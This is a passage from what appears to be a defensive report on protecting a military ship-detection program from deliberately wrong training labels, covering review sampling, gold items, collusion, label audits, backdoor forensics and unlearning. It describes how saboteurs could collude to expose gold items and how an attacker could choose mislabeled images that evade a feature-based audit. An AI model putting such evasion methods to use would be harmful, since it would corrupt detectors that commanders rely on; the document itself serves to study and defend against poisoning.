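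*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that used human annotators, 52% reported agreement between annotators, 18% estimated an error rate and 9% used gold items. Only two papers used Dawid-Skene. Military vendors may do better, but an office shouldn't assume that "quality controlled" means a vendor ran more than one of these checks.

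In the ship-image program, reviewers check 250 of each labeler's 2,500 images. If an honest labeler gets 5% wrong, the reviewers will find 12 or 13 errors. If someone rushes and gets 15% wrong, they will find about 37, far more than chance would explain. If a labeler has the ordinary 5% error rate but also mislabels every frigate, the count rises only to about 15, because the 250 images include just two or three frigates. Roughly one honest labeler in four would reach that count by chance.

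A review's accuracy also depends on how carefully the reviewers check. TACRED is a collection of sentences labeled with the relation between two names. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later inspected every example and found that 23.9% were. Sample size can't explain this gap. At a true rate of 23.9%, 300 random examples should contain about 72 errors, give or take 14, and the first inspectors found about 20. They probably overlooked errors or applied a looser standard. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, and recommend at least 500 examples, but a larger sample checked in the same way would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

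### How many images to review

Suppose the office knows that honest labelers get 5% of images wrong and wants to notice if the rate rises. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of wrong labels in a random sample follows the binomial distribution, as NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* explains. NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses the normal approximation to this distribution to derive the sample size. For a test that looks only for a rise, from p₀ to p₁, it comes to

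n ≈ [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Rise in the overall error rate | Extra wrong labels in the collection | Images to review | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 15,000 | About 380 | 6 hours |
| 5% to 5.475% (half the frigates mislabeled) | 2,375 | About 13,400 | 223 hours |
| 5% to 5.1% | 500 | About 296,000 | 4,930 hours |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of images. For a collection of 500,000, the last figure falls to about 186,000, still more than a third of the images.

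The vendor's reviewers check 50,000 images, which in theory is a large enough sample to reveal the attack on the frigate labels. But nobody knows the rate of accidental errors to within half a percentage point. New labelers or a batch of cloudy images could shift it by that much, so a change of that size would give the office no reason to suspect sabotage.

Sorting the errors by type of ship helps far more than enlarging the sample. If the office checks ten images of the frigate and the labelers are honest, three or more labels will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If saboteurs have mislabeled half the frigates, three or more will be wrong about 95% of the time. Checking ten frigate images therefore distinguishes sabotage from honest error more clearly than computing a single average over 13,400 random images. A random sample of 1,000 images should contain about ten frigates.

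The vendor's labels record only "warship", so the person checking has to note the type as well. The office also has to sort images by what the ship really is, because a check of 100 images labeled "warship" will never find a frigate labeled "cargo ship". The contract's check of 100 images per class has the same problem, so the office should choose those images using something other than the label, such as the proposing model's guesses, the office's own records or the locations of naval bases. None of these sources is complete, and a corrupted model's guesses could leave out the mislabeled images the office needs to find.

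### Gold items and rare ships

Gold items measure a labeler's accuracy directly, because the office already knows the answers. Suppose the office gives each labeler 125 of them, one for every 20 real images, with the same mix of ships as the collection, of which 1% are the frigate. The chance that a labeler's gold items include no frigate is 0.99¹²⁵, or 28%. If they include one and the labeler gets only that item wrong, the score is 124 out of 125, or 99.2%. An honest labeler with a 5% error rate scores about 95%, so a careful saboteur would appear to be one of the best labelers.

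*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a gold check on a satellite image collection built by staff from a DoD innovation unit, NGA and the satellite company DigitalGlobe. Experts labeled six areas of one square kilometer from each batch for comparison. To pass, a batch had to include 95% of the objects the experts had marked, and 75% of its boxes had to match theirs. Buildings and small cars were by far the most common objects, so a batch could miss every example of a rare vehicle and still pass. The gold areas could also contain no examples of a rare class. Four batches would give 24 gold areas out of more than 1,400, and if a class had only 15 objects scattered over the whole collection, the chance that at least one fell in those 24 areas would be about 23%.

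The office can fix this by making 25 of each labeler's 125 gold items frigates, instead of drawing gold items at random. A random draw would need about 1,000 gold items per labeler to include ten frigates, which is 40% of the labeler's real workload. If real items are assigned at random, each labeler also receives about 25 real frigates, so about half of the frigates that person sees are tests.

Suppose a saboteur mislabels ten frigates. If only one gold item were a frigate, the saboteur would have a 62% chance of avoiding it. With 25 gold frigates, the chance of avoiding them all drops to about 1 in 3,000, and around five of the ten wrong labels will land on gold items. An honest labeler misses five or more of 25 less than 1% of the time, but among 200 labelers, one or two honest people would still miss that many. A bad score is therefore a reason to check more of someone's work before drawing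 conclusions.

Gold items stop working once labelers can recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag gold questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that the method can be vulnerable to collusion. The ship-image program is particularly exposed to collusion because each real image goes to one labeler, so two labelers who discover they received the same image know it is probably a test.

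Colluding labelers can find gold images by checking which images they have in common, and this is easier when the pool of gold images is small. Suppose the labelers label gold frigates 5,000 times in total. If the office has 1,000 different ones, each goes to five people, and 20 colluding labelers could expose about 8% of them. If it has only 50, each goes to 100 people, and the group could expose practically all of them. Sending some ordinary images to several people would also help, because labelers could then no longer assume that a shared image is a test.

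This design costs more than the contract estimated. The estimate of $1,800 for the vendor's work on gold items assumed that one labeler would answer each of the 5,000 items. If five labelers answer each item, the vendor's labor costs about $9,200 at $22 an hour.

Gold items should include difficult images. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers were much better than poor ones on hard tasks but differed very little from them on easy tasks. An image of an aircraft carrier in clear weather, for example, would do little to separate good labelers from poor ones. At least two analysts should agree on the answer for a hard image before the office uses it to judge labelers.

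Preference labels are harder to check because many comparisons have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using questions whose answers are highly certain. Such questions can show whether a rater reads the summaries. But a rater who favors summaries that hide a disputed report only when the choice is close would still answer all of these questions correctly.

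### Majority votes and collusion

If three people label each image and the majority decides, one person can't determine a label alone. If a share c of labelers collude and images are assigned at random, the chance that colluders hold at least two of the three votes is 3c²(1 − c) + c³.

| Labelers who collude | Images they decide with one label | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (20 of 200) | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
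| 30% (60 of 200) | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% (120 of 200) | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

The formula treats each vote as an independent draw from the full pool. Because nobody votes twice on an image, the exact figures for 20 colluders among 200 are slightly lower, at 2.7% and 0.76%.

With three labels per image, 20 colluders would decide the vote on about 140 of the 5,000 frigate images, but they need more than 2,500 to make the detector miss the frigate. They also have to recognize the ship and choose the same wrong answer. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) models colluders as workers who all give the same answer, which does the most damage to a vote but takes some organization.

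Honest mistakes help the colluders a little. If honest labelers mistake 5% of frigates for cargo ships, a lone colluder sometimes wins the vote because one honest labeler makes the same mistake. The share of mislabeled frigates then rises from 2.8% to about 5.7%, still far below half.

These figures depend on random assignment. The five warship specialists are a small group and need a different rule. The table shows the share of frigates that would be mislabeled, assuming honest specialists make no mistakes.

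| Colluding specialists | One label | Majority of three | Two labels, analysts settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 60% |

Three colluders do better against a majority vote than against a single label, because a vote strengthens whichever side is larger. The arrangement in the last column, which was a condition for approving the vendor, is cheaper and safer. If each specialist is wrong 5% of the time, the specialists will disagree on up to about 9.5% of the 12,500 images, which gives the analysts about 20 hours of work.

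Adding a second and third label across the whole collection would cost about $367,000 more in wages. To spend less, the vendor could limit the extra labels to likely warships and a random sample of everything else. The votes can also help identify colluders. If 10% of labelers colluded, each colluder would be grouped with two honest colleagues on about 81% of the frigates he or she labeled. Losing those votes would leave a record of the colluder repeatedly mislabeling frigates. The office should therefore ask the vendor for the individual votes as well as the result.

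### Agreement and estimated reliability

Agreement between labelers can look high simply because most images show nothing unusual. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 images.

| | Second labeler: warship | Second labeler: other |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: warship | 60 | 40 |
| First labeler: other | 40 | 860 |

They agree on 920 images, or 92%. But each calls 10% of the images warships, so even if they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

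κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On one common scale, 0.56 is "moderate", though Klie and colleagues point out that such boundaries are arbitrary.

Suppose that ten of the 60 images both called warships show the frigate, and that the second labeler starts marking frigates as cargo ships. Kappa falls to about 0.48. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move kappa by about 0.09 in either direction, so the drop could be due to chance. If both labelers mark frigates as cargo ships, they still agree on 92% of images and kappa is about 0.51. Klie and colleagues suggest calculating agreement separately for each label. For frigates, agreement between an honest labeler and a saboteur would be close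 to zero.

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, goes further and estimates how reliable each labeler is without any gold items. It needs several labels per image and works in rounds:

1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at each image's class.
2. Compare each labeler's answers with those guesses, and estimate how often that person gives each answer for each class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every image, so that reliable labelers count for more.
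4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose two labelers who are each right 60% of the time answer "cargo ship" and a third who is right 95% of the time answers "warship". If both classes are equally common, the odds of a warship are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the resulting label is "warship" despite the majority. If only one ship in ten is a warship, the odds fall to just under even. A good labeler who reports a rare class therefore needs more support from other labelers than one who reports a common class.

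Dawid-Skene does well in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, whose error rates differed between two classes. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid-Skene kept the lowest error with up to 40% adversarial annotators, while majority voting became much worse.

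These results may not hold for colluders. Dawid-Skene assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently given the true class, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that collusion can be particularly harmful to methods that rely on this assumption. If all five specialists labeled every frigate and three colluded, the first guess would be wrong each time. The method would probably label the frigates as cargo ships and estimate that the two honest specialists tend to mistake cargo ships for warships. It couldn't estimate much for the landing ship, because three labels on each of 40 images make 120 labels, fewer than one per labeler.

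Shared mistakes can also come from an unclear instruction or from the model that proposes the labels. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that if a shared bias persists, methods that assume independent judgments can assign a wrong label a confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose a reviewer approves a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the label is equally likely to be right or wrong before review, three approvals seem to make it 99% likely to be right. But if a misleading guide causes reviewers to approve this mistake 90% of the time too, the label is still equally likely to be right or wrong after three approvals.

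Yang and colleagues distinguish between asking someone to approve an existing label and asking for a new one, and show when a new label can resolve doubts that repeated approvals can't. Their experiments used text and simulated data, and the savings over simpler methods were modest. The distinction is still useful for the ship-image program, where reviewers should give their own label before they see the labeler's choice or the model's proposal.

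### What happened with real workers

In one crowdsourcing project, the usual entry requirements failed to keep out bad workers. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. In trials, 79.8% of answers matched the majority, but in the first two full batches the figure fell to 74.6% and 71.0%. A few very active workers had been answering at random or following a fixed pattern without reading the posts. The approval requirement hadn't excluded them because customers are often reluctant to reject work.

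The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the others, and replaced the work of anyone below 25%. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree with the majority increases agreement whether or not the majority is right.

Rizoiu and colleagues call these workers malicious but describe people saving effort. Their filter would do little against a careful saboteur. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were labeled "neither", so someone who chose "neither" every time would have matched the majority on most posts and passed easily. On a military project, a labeler who mislabeled only frigates would pass even more easily.

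*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters correctly identify spammers, meaning workers who give low-quality answers. It used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One had 19 spammers among 123 people who rated harmful language, and the other had 40 among 207 people who answered a survey about crowd work. The filters ranked people by their agreement with others or by an estimate of their competence.

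Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat a fixed answer, whereas the filters worked best on simulated spammers who answered at random. On the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers away from those of the genuine workers, because the filters removed honest people with minority views.

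Both datasets record opinions, so the distortion matters more for preference ratings than for ship labels. An office that removes the 20 raters who agree least with the others might lose the officers who care most about disputed reports. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a similar problem with Dawid-Skene, which treated legitimate disagreement about harmful language as incompetence. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as the time spent on each task and questions with verifiable answers. This is a good reason for a military program to use agreement to decide whose work to check, and to use gold items or expert labels to judge that work.

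### Ambiguous and restricted images

A saboteur who mislabels a blurred ship can pass it off as an honest mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labeling errors into those due to the item, the person and the circumstances, such as tiredness. In its data, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. If the same ratio held for ships, a labeler who gets 5% of clear images wrong would get about 32% of ambiguous ones wrong. The ratio is probably a bit too high, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the labels themselves.

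The office can leave labelers fewer excuses for wrong labels by giving them a way to record doubt. On xView, labelers who couldn't identify the exact type of object chose a more general category. The ship-image program could allow the answer "warship or civilian ship, unclear" and send those images to the analysts. It should also compare how often each labeler uses that answer on the same images, since someone could mark easily identifiable frigates as unclear.

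Discarding disputed images is riskier. Rizoiu and colleagues discarded posts on which fewer than five of eight workers agreed, which is reasonable in opinion research. But if the office kept only images on which all three labelers agreed, a single colluder could remove a frigate image from the training data by disagreeing. If 10% of labelers colluded, 27% of frigate images would have at least one colluder among their three labelers.

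It is hard to find a second person to check the labels on classified or otherwise restricted images. Perhaps ten people have both the clearance and the knowledge to label a certain radar image. If they take turns reviewing each other's labels, as labelers did on xView, a saboteur among them will eventually be the reviewer. They may also recognize one another's work, and a junior analyst may hesitate to overrule a senior one.

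An office in this position could borrow a few cleared analysts from another agency for a day and have them label a sample without seeing the existing answers. It might also crop images to show the ship but not its location, if security officials agree that more people can then see them. Having the same person relabel an image a month later would reveal careless work but not sabotage, because a saboteur can repeat the wrong answer. If no second person is available, the office should record that one person made the labels and nobody else checked them.

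### Dividing up the experts' time

At one minute per image, analysts can check 6,000 images in 100 hours, which costs $2,800 to $4,800 at NGA's rates. A random sample of 6,000 would include about 60 frigates, which is plenty if the analysts record each ship's type, but it would have a 62% chance of including none of the 40 landing ships. The following division makes better use of the same hours.

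| Images to check | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that might be the new landing ship | 100 | 21 wrong labels are enough to hide it |
| Ten warship types that would do the most harm if missed, 200 images each | 2,000 | Enough to see a pattern in any one of them |
| Ships labeled as civilian near naval bases | 2,000 | Mislabeled warships are more likely there |
| Random images from the whole collection | 1,900 | Estimates the overall error rate to within about one percentage point, and may reveal a problem nobody expected |

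The same priorities should decide which ships appear among the gold items. The office can't give every labeler 25 gold images of each of 20 ship types, because that would add 500 images to each person's workload. The people who will use the detector should choose the types, since they know which missed ship would be worst. The vendor shouldn't learn the list, because a saboteur could then pick a type that gets little attention. Software that looks for suspicious labels can suggest further images to check.

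### Test labels from someone else

All these checks can fail, so the office also needs a test that doesn't depend on them. The test set has 1,000 warships, 100 of which are the frigate. The table shows what the evaluators would report if the detector finds 95% of the other warships and somebody has marked every frigate as a cargo ship.

| Training labels | Test labels | Reported warship recall |
|---|---|---|
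| Correct | Correct | 95% |
| Every frigate marked as a cargo ship | Correct | 85.5% |
| Every frigate marked as a cargo ship | Every frigate marked as a cargo ship | 95% |

The matching errors in the last row hide the problem completely. Either sabotage or a mistake in the vendor's labeling guide could cause them.

It is common to split one labeled collection into training and test images. Lam and colleagues did this with xView, whose labelers all worked at a single facility. This is acceptable for a research benchmark, which is meant to compare algorithms on the same labels. But a military buyer wants to know whether the detector finds real ships, so the test images have to be labeled by different people than the training images.

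The office's analysts should label the test images without seeing the vendor's labels or the model's proposals, because they could repeat any errors in them. Someone other than the vendor should also check the class definitions against reference material. The analysts will make mistakes too. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test portion of a standard text dataset, and 5.8% in ImageNet, a widely used image collection. Having two analysts label each warship in the test set would take about 17 extra hours.

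The test set also needs enough images of each important type of ship. To measure a recall of around 90% to within ten percentage points, the office needs about 35 images of each type. It has enough frigates, with 100, and it can add images of other warships as long as it gives them less weight in the overall score. The whole training collection has only 40 images of the landing ship, so moving 35 to the test set would leave only five for training. The office could look for more images from other satellites or allied navies. If it finds none, it should tell the commanders who will rely on the detector that nobody knows how often the detector misses that ship.

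## Finding and removing deliberately wrong labels

Testing a detector against independent labels can show that it misses a frigate, but not which of the 500,000 training labels caused the problem. Software can narrow the search by comparing each label with the labels of images that look similar. This comparison, called a label audit, produces a list of suspicious labels, and a person still has to look at the images to decide which are wrong.

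### How a label audit works

An audit starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Images that look alike get similar lists. The smallest version of DINOv2, a public encoder that Meta trained on unlabeled images, produces 384 numbers per image. The software compares two images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and lower when the images have less in common.

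The nearest-neighbor check finds the images most similar to a given image, often 20 of them, and calculates the share that have a different label. If 17 of the 20 neighbors of an image labeled "cargo ship" are labeled "warship", the image's score is 17/20, or 0.85. A simple rule flags every image with a score above 0.5.

The prototype check averages the features of all images with the same label and treats that average, or prototype, as typical of the class. Suppose a ship labeled as a cargo ship has a similarity of 0.71 to the warship prototype and 0.58 to the cargo ship prototype. Its score is the difference, 0.13. A ship closest to the prototype for its own label scores zero.

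Confident Learning trains a classifier on part of the collection and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It flags an image if the predicted probability of a class other than its label is at least as high as the average for images labeled as that class.

SPECTRE, a defense against backdoors, trains a model on the suspect labels and looks within each class for a group of images whose features differ statistically from the others. It then deletes a fixed share of each class, starting with the most unusual images, without checking whether each label fits its image.

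The neighbor check can fail against targeted mislabeling. Suppose saboteurs have labeled 54% of the frigates as cargo ships, enough to make the detector miss frigates, and each frigate's nearest neighbors are other frigates. A wrong label then differs from about 46% of the neighboring labels, and a correct label differs from about 54%, so the software would flag more of the correct labels than the wrong ones.

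The prototype check could avoid this, because 2,700 wrong labels hardly change the average of 50,000 warships. But that average also includes aircraft carriers and submarines, so a frigate may not resemble it much. Landing ships, which are rare, may resemble it even less, so the software could flag their correct labels as suspicious.

### Testing the audits against FLIP

Dey and Islam tested all four methods against FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. To find out whether audits fail because of the comparison they make or the features they use, they kept the comparison and the wrong labels the same and changed only the source of the features.

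They measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In one test, the wrong labels were meant to make a model classify dogs as cats. The neighbor check scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used features from a model trained on those labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, which was not trained on them. Training on the wrong labels had moved the features of the mislabeled dogs close to those of the cats, so the dogs' wrong labels no longer looked out of place.

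The wrong labels, not the small network's design, had ruined the features in the first test. When Dey and Islam trained the same network on correct labels, the score rose to 0.995, so DINOv2 didn't do better simply because it is a better encoder. A program office couldn't train the network this way, because if it had the correct labels it wouldn't need an audit.

Even with an AUROC of 0.967, finding the wrong labels takes a lot of checking. The collection had 1,500 wrong labels and 48,500 correct ones, so on average about 1,600 correct labels ranked above each wrong one.

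Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. Attack success is how often the model assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The prototype check in the table used DINOv2 features and excluded the most unusual 20% of each class from the averages.

| Attack | Defense | Images deleted (of 50,000) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
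| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks classified as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks classified as deer | Prototype check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs classified as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs classified as cats | Prototype check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE is a fair baseline for judging the prototype check. Jha and colleagues, who created FLIP, recommend SPECTRE, and two of them helped develop it. Dey and Islam's version also stopped the truck attack about as well as the published version did. But their version deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype check deleted 6% of the collection and produced a better model.

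The prototype check stopped the truck attack completely, but on three harder pairs the attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time for dogs classified as cats, 24.4% for cats as dogs and 24.6% for cars as trucks. Part of this is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats.

Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted the images of one class whose neighbors were already mostly from the other. They found 265 such dogs in the dog-cat pair and no such trucks in the truck-deer pair. An attacker can mislabel those 265 dogs as cats without the neighbor check flagging them. All three harder pairs had such images, but Dey and Islam tested only one pair without any, so the count is promising as a warning sign but not yet established. For ships, it suggests that an audit would be worse at catching a frigate mislabeled as a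 similar patrol vessel than one mislabeled as a container ship.

### Why a good detection score can mislead

On the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype check, 0.959 against 0.951. But after each method deleted 2,728 images, attack success was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the prototype check. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked images are deleted, and the prototype check found many more of the wrong labels among those.

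An attacker who knows which check the office uses can also choose wrong labels that avoid it. When Dey and Islam simulated this on the dog attack, the prototype check found 1.4% of the wrong labels, while the cruder neighbor check found 58.5%. Switching checks didn't clearly help the retrained model, though, and deleting suspicious images lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

Hiding from the audit also weakened the attack. The reported figures imply that it succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defense, compared with 94.7% when the attacker ignored the audit. But the simulated attacker chose only which images to mislabel, not which wrong label each would get, so an attacker who chose both might do better.

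Dey and Islam's October 2026 preprint covers one collection of small pictures, one network design and one attack family. They tested deletion but not correction. In the ship-image program, deleting 20% of every class would remove eight of the 40 landing ships. Sending the flagged images to people for relabeling would be better. If the audit flagged 6% of the 500,000 images, relabeling them would take 500 hours at one minute each.

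The software needs little computing time. DINOv2 processed the 50,000 pictures in under five minutes on one graphics processor, and calculating the prototype scores took less than a tenth of a second. At that rate, the ship collection would take about 46 minutes.

### Radar and infrared images

DINOv2 had already been trained on the kind of picture in Dey and Islam's test. A simple neighbor comparison using its features classified 96.3% of the pictures correctly. Dey and Islam warn that similar images may not group together in a field the encoder wasn't trained on, such as satellite imagery.

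Radar and infrared images differ even more from ordinary photographs. Infrared images usually lack color and fine texture, according to *DuGI-MAE* (2025), which collected about 590,000 of them to train encoders without labels and considerably improved results on infrared tasks. Such an encoder would suit an audit well because its training doesn't use the suspect labels.

General-purpose features can still be a useful starting point. In *Repurposing RGB-based Foundation Model for Depth Estimation on Thermal Images* (2026), a system built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, estimated distances in thermal images with about 30% less error than an earlier system. But the DINOv3 system needed further training on thermal images, and estimating distance is a different task from recognizing a ship.

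*Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) keeps one DINOv3 encoder fixed for optical images and adapts a second to radar. It builds a prototype for each class from labeled optical images. If an office adapted an encoder with the labels it wanted to audit, the encoder could lose the independence from those labels that made DINOv2 useful.

None of these papers tests a label audit, so the office should run its own trial. It can copy the 10,000 test images, which its analysts labeled, and change the labels on 54 of the 100 frigates. It can then run the audit and count how many of the 54 are among the 600 most suspicious images. The same trial on radar images would show whether the encoder groups similar ships together. To learn whether the audit makes the detector safer, the office also has to plant wrong labels in a copy of the training data,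 delete or correct what the audit finds, retrain the detector and count the frigates it misses.

### Responding to a suspicion

A suspicion can come from an audit, a failed test or the vendor's own notice. Suppose the platform assigned the images at random, and labeler 117 gets nine of the 25 gold frigates wrong but almost everything else right. An honest labeler with a 5% error rate would miss nine or more about twice in a million cases, so bad luck is very unlikely. A misread instruction is still possible. The office can respond in this order:

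1. Preserve the records. The office copies the label histories, assignment and login records, instructions, training file and trained detector before it questions anyone. It uses its own copy of each batch where it can, because a platform administrator could have changed labels through labeler 117's account.
2. Suspend the labeler's access. The vendor blocks every account the person can use on the same day. It should keep paying the person and describe the step as a precaution, since nobody has shown intent.
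3. Isolate the labels. The prime contractor takes all 2,500 images out of the training file but keeps them, along with any other label the person reviewed or changed. About 25 of the images should show the frigate.
4. Relabel a targeted sample. The office's analysts label about 250 likely warships from the batch and 250 other images, mixed with 500 images from another labeler. They don't see the existing labels or know who made them. This takes about 17 hours.
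5. Retrain and compare. Once other people have relabeled the rest of the batch, the prime contractor trains the detector on the original labels and on the corrected ones. It repeats both several times, because results vary by chance, and compares them on the frigates in the test set.
6. Check other programs. The vendor lists every other project the person worked on, and the office passes its findings to those customers through their contracting officers.
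7. Inform the authorizing official. The report covers which labels were wrong, what the tests found and what remains uncertain. If the detector is already in use, the official should hear on the first day, so that commanders know not to rely on it for frigates.

Suppose the analysts find that labeler 117 mislabeled ten of the 25 frigates but made ordinary mistakes elsewhere. Ten wrong labels are 0.2% of the 5,000 frigates, so correcting them probably won't change the detector's performance. That result wouldn't rule out sabotage, since one labeler who is assigned random images can do little damage even deliberately.

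The office's main concern is then whether other labelers did the same. It can search the whole collection for images similar to the ten mislabeled ones that are also labeled "cargo ship". This search could work even if most frigates have the wrong label, because it looks for similar ships instead of labels that disagree.

### When labeler records are missing

The third step depends on a record of who made each label. If the vendor delivered only the final labels, the office would know that about one label in 200 came from labeler 117 but not which ones. An audit wouldn't identify them, since any of the 200 labelers could have made a suspicious label.

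| What the records show | Images to recheck | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| The worker behind each label | 2,500 | 42 hours |
| Only that the subcontractor made the label | 150,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Nothing | 500,000 | 8,330 hours |

The office may instead know that its detector misses a ship but have no suspect. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to trace such an error back to the training data. The software groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It estimates what would happen without each group, rules out the groups that didn't contribute to the error and repeats this until only the responsible examples remain.

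Across six kinds of attack, the method found more than 96.8% of the examples that were part of the attack, and more than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were correctly identified. An older technique, which estimates each example's influence separately, scored below 69% on both measures in a test on CIFAR-10.

In all six attacks, however, the attacker altered the images or files, and sometimes their labels too. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that the method does worse when some classes are much larger than others, as they are in the ship collection.

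Shan and colleagues stress that tracing must be very precise because a mistake could lead to a false accusation. If 1.6% of 2,700 identified images were wrongly identified, that would be about 43 images, possibly each from a different labeler. The office should therefore look for people who labeled many of the identified images. Tracing also requires records of who labeled each image, because it identifies only the images.

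### Removing the effect without full retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen training examples by adjusting the finished model instead of training a new one. One simple method is to give the bad images random labels and continue training briefly, which breaks the link the model had learned between those images and their wrong labels.

Unlearning can work well for accidental errors. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (De Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) tested it on about 310,000 food photographs, roughly 20% of which had wrong labels. The original model was right 71.3% of the time. Unlearning the known errors raised this to 73.1% in 41 minutes, while retraining without them reached 74.2% in 422 minutes. Unlearning achieved about 62% of the improvement from retraining in about a tenth of the time, though each figure comes from a single run.

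Deliberate errors are harder to remove. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested several methods on flipped labels, and none fully removed their effect, although one took only 21 seconds. *MUBox* (2025) found that some methods preserved a model's accuracy but failed to remove the influence of the flipped labels.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each a complete list of the altered examples and up to a tenth of the original computing time. None consistently matched retraining. Continuing to train on clean data restored much of the accuracy lost to a general attack, but usually failed against an attack on particular images. The image attacks changed pixels, not labels, but the result is still a warning for the ship-image program, because a detector could regain its average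 score and still miss the frigate.

Retraining can fail too if the office has found only some of the wrong labels. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining wasn't enough to undo the harm. Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, ran tests in which investigators knew anywhere from one bad example to all of them, and found that retraining repaired 40.68% of the damage from hidden triggers. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the known bad examples, repaired 83.41%, and Schoepf's own method repaired 93.72%. But Selective Synaptic Dampening was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found disappointing, so its success depends on the attack.

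Partial cleanup should work better against plain mislabeling, which involves no hidden trigger that could survive it. Suppose 2,700 of the 5,000 frigates have wrong labels and the office finds 80% of them. If it deletes those images, 540 of the remaining 2,840 frigates, or 19%, still have wrong labels. If it corrects them, the share falls to 11%. The detector's estimate for a clear image of a frigate, calculated as for look-alike images, would rise from 0.46 to about 0.81 after deletion and 0.89 after correction. Both are above the alarm threshold of 0.5, but correction leaves a wider margin for blurred images.

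The office should therefore correct the labels and retrain the detector, since an ordinary ship detector is probably cheap enough to train again. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary repair or for a model that costs much more to train.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method that might help when the program can't get a pretrained model's training data. The method uses a small separate dataset to estimate how wrong labels change a model's weights, then subtracts that change from the finished model. When the researchers applied it to models trained on two standard image collections, the predictions that changed first were often for training images that looked mislabeled or ambiguous. Those collections contained ordinary labeling mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the method would undo sabotage.
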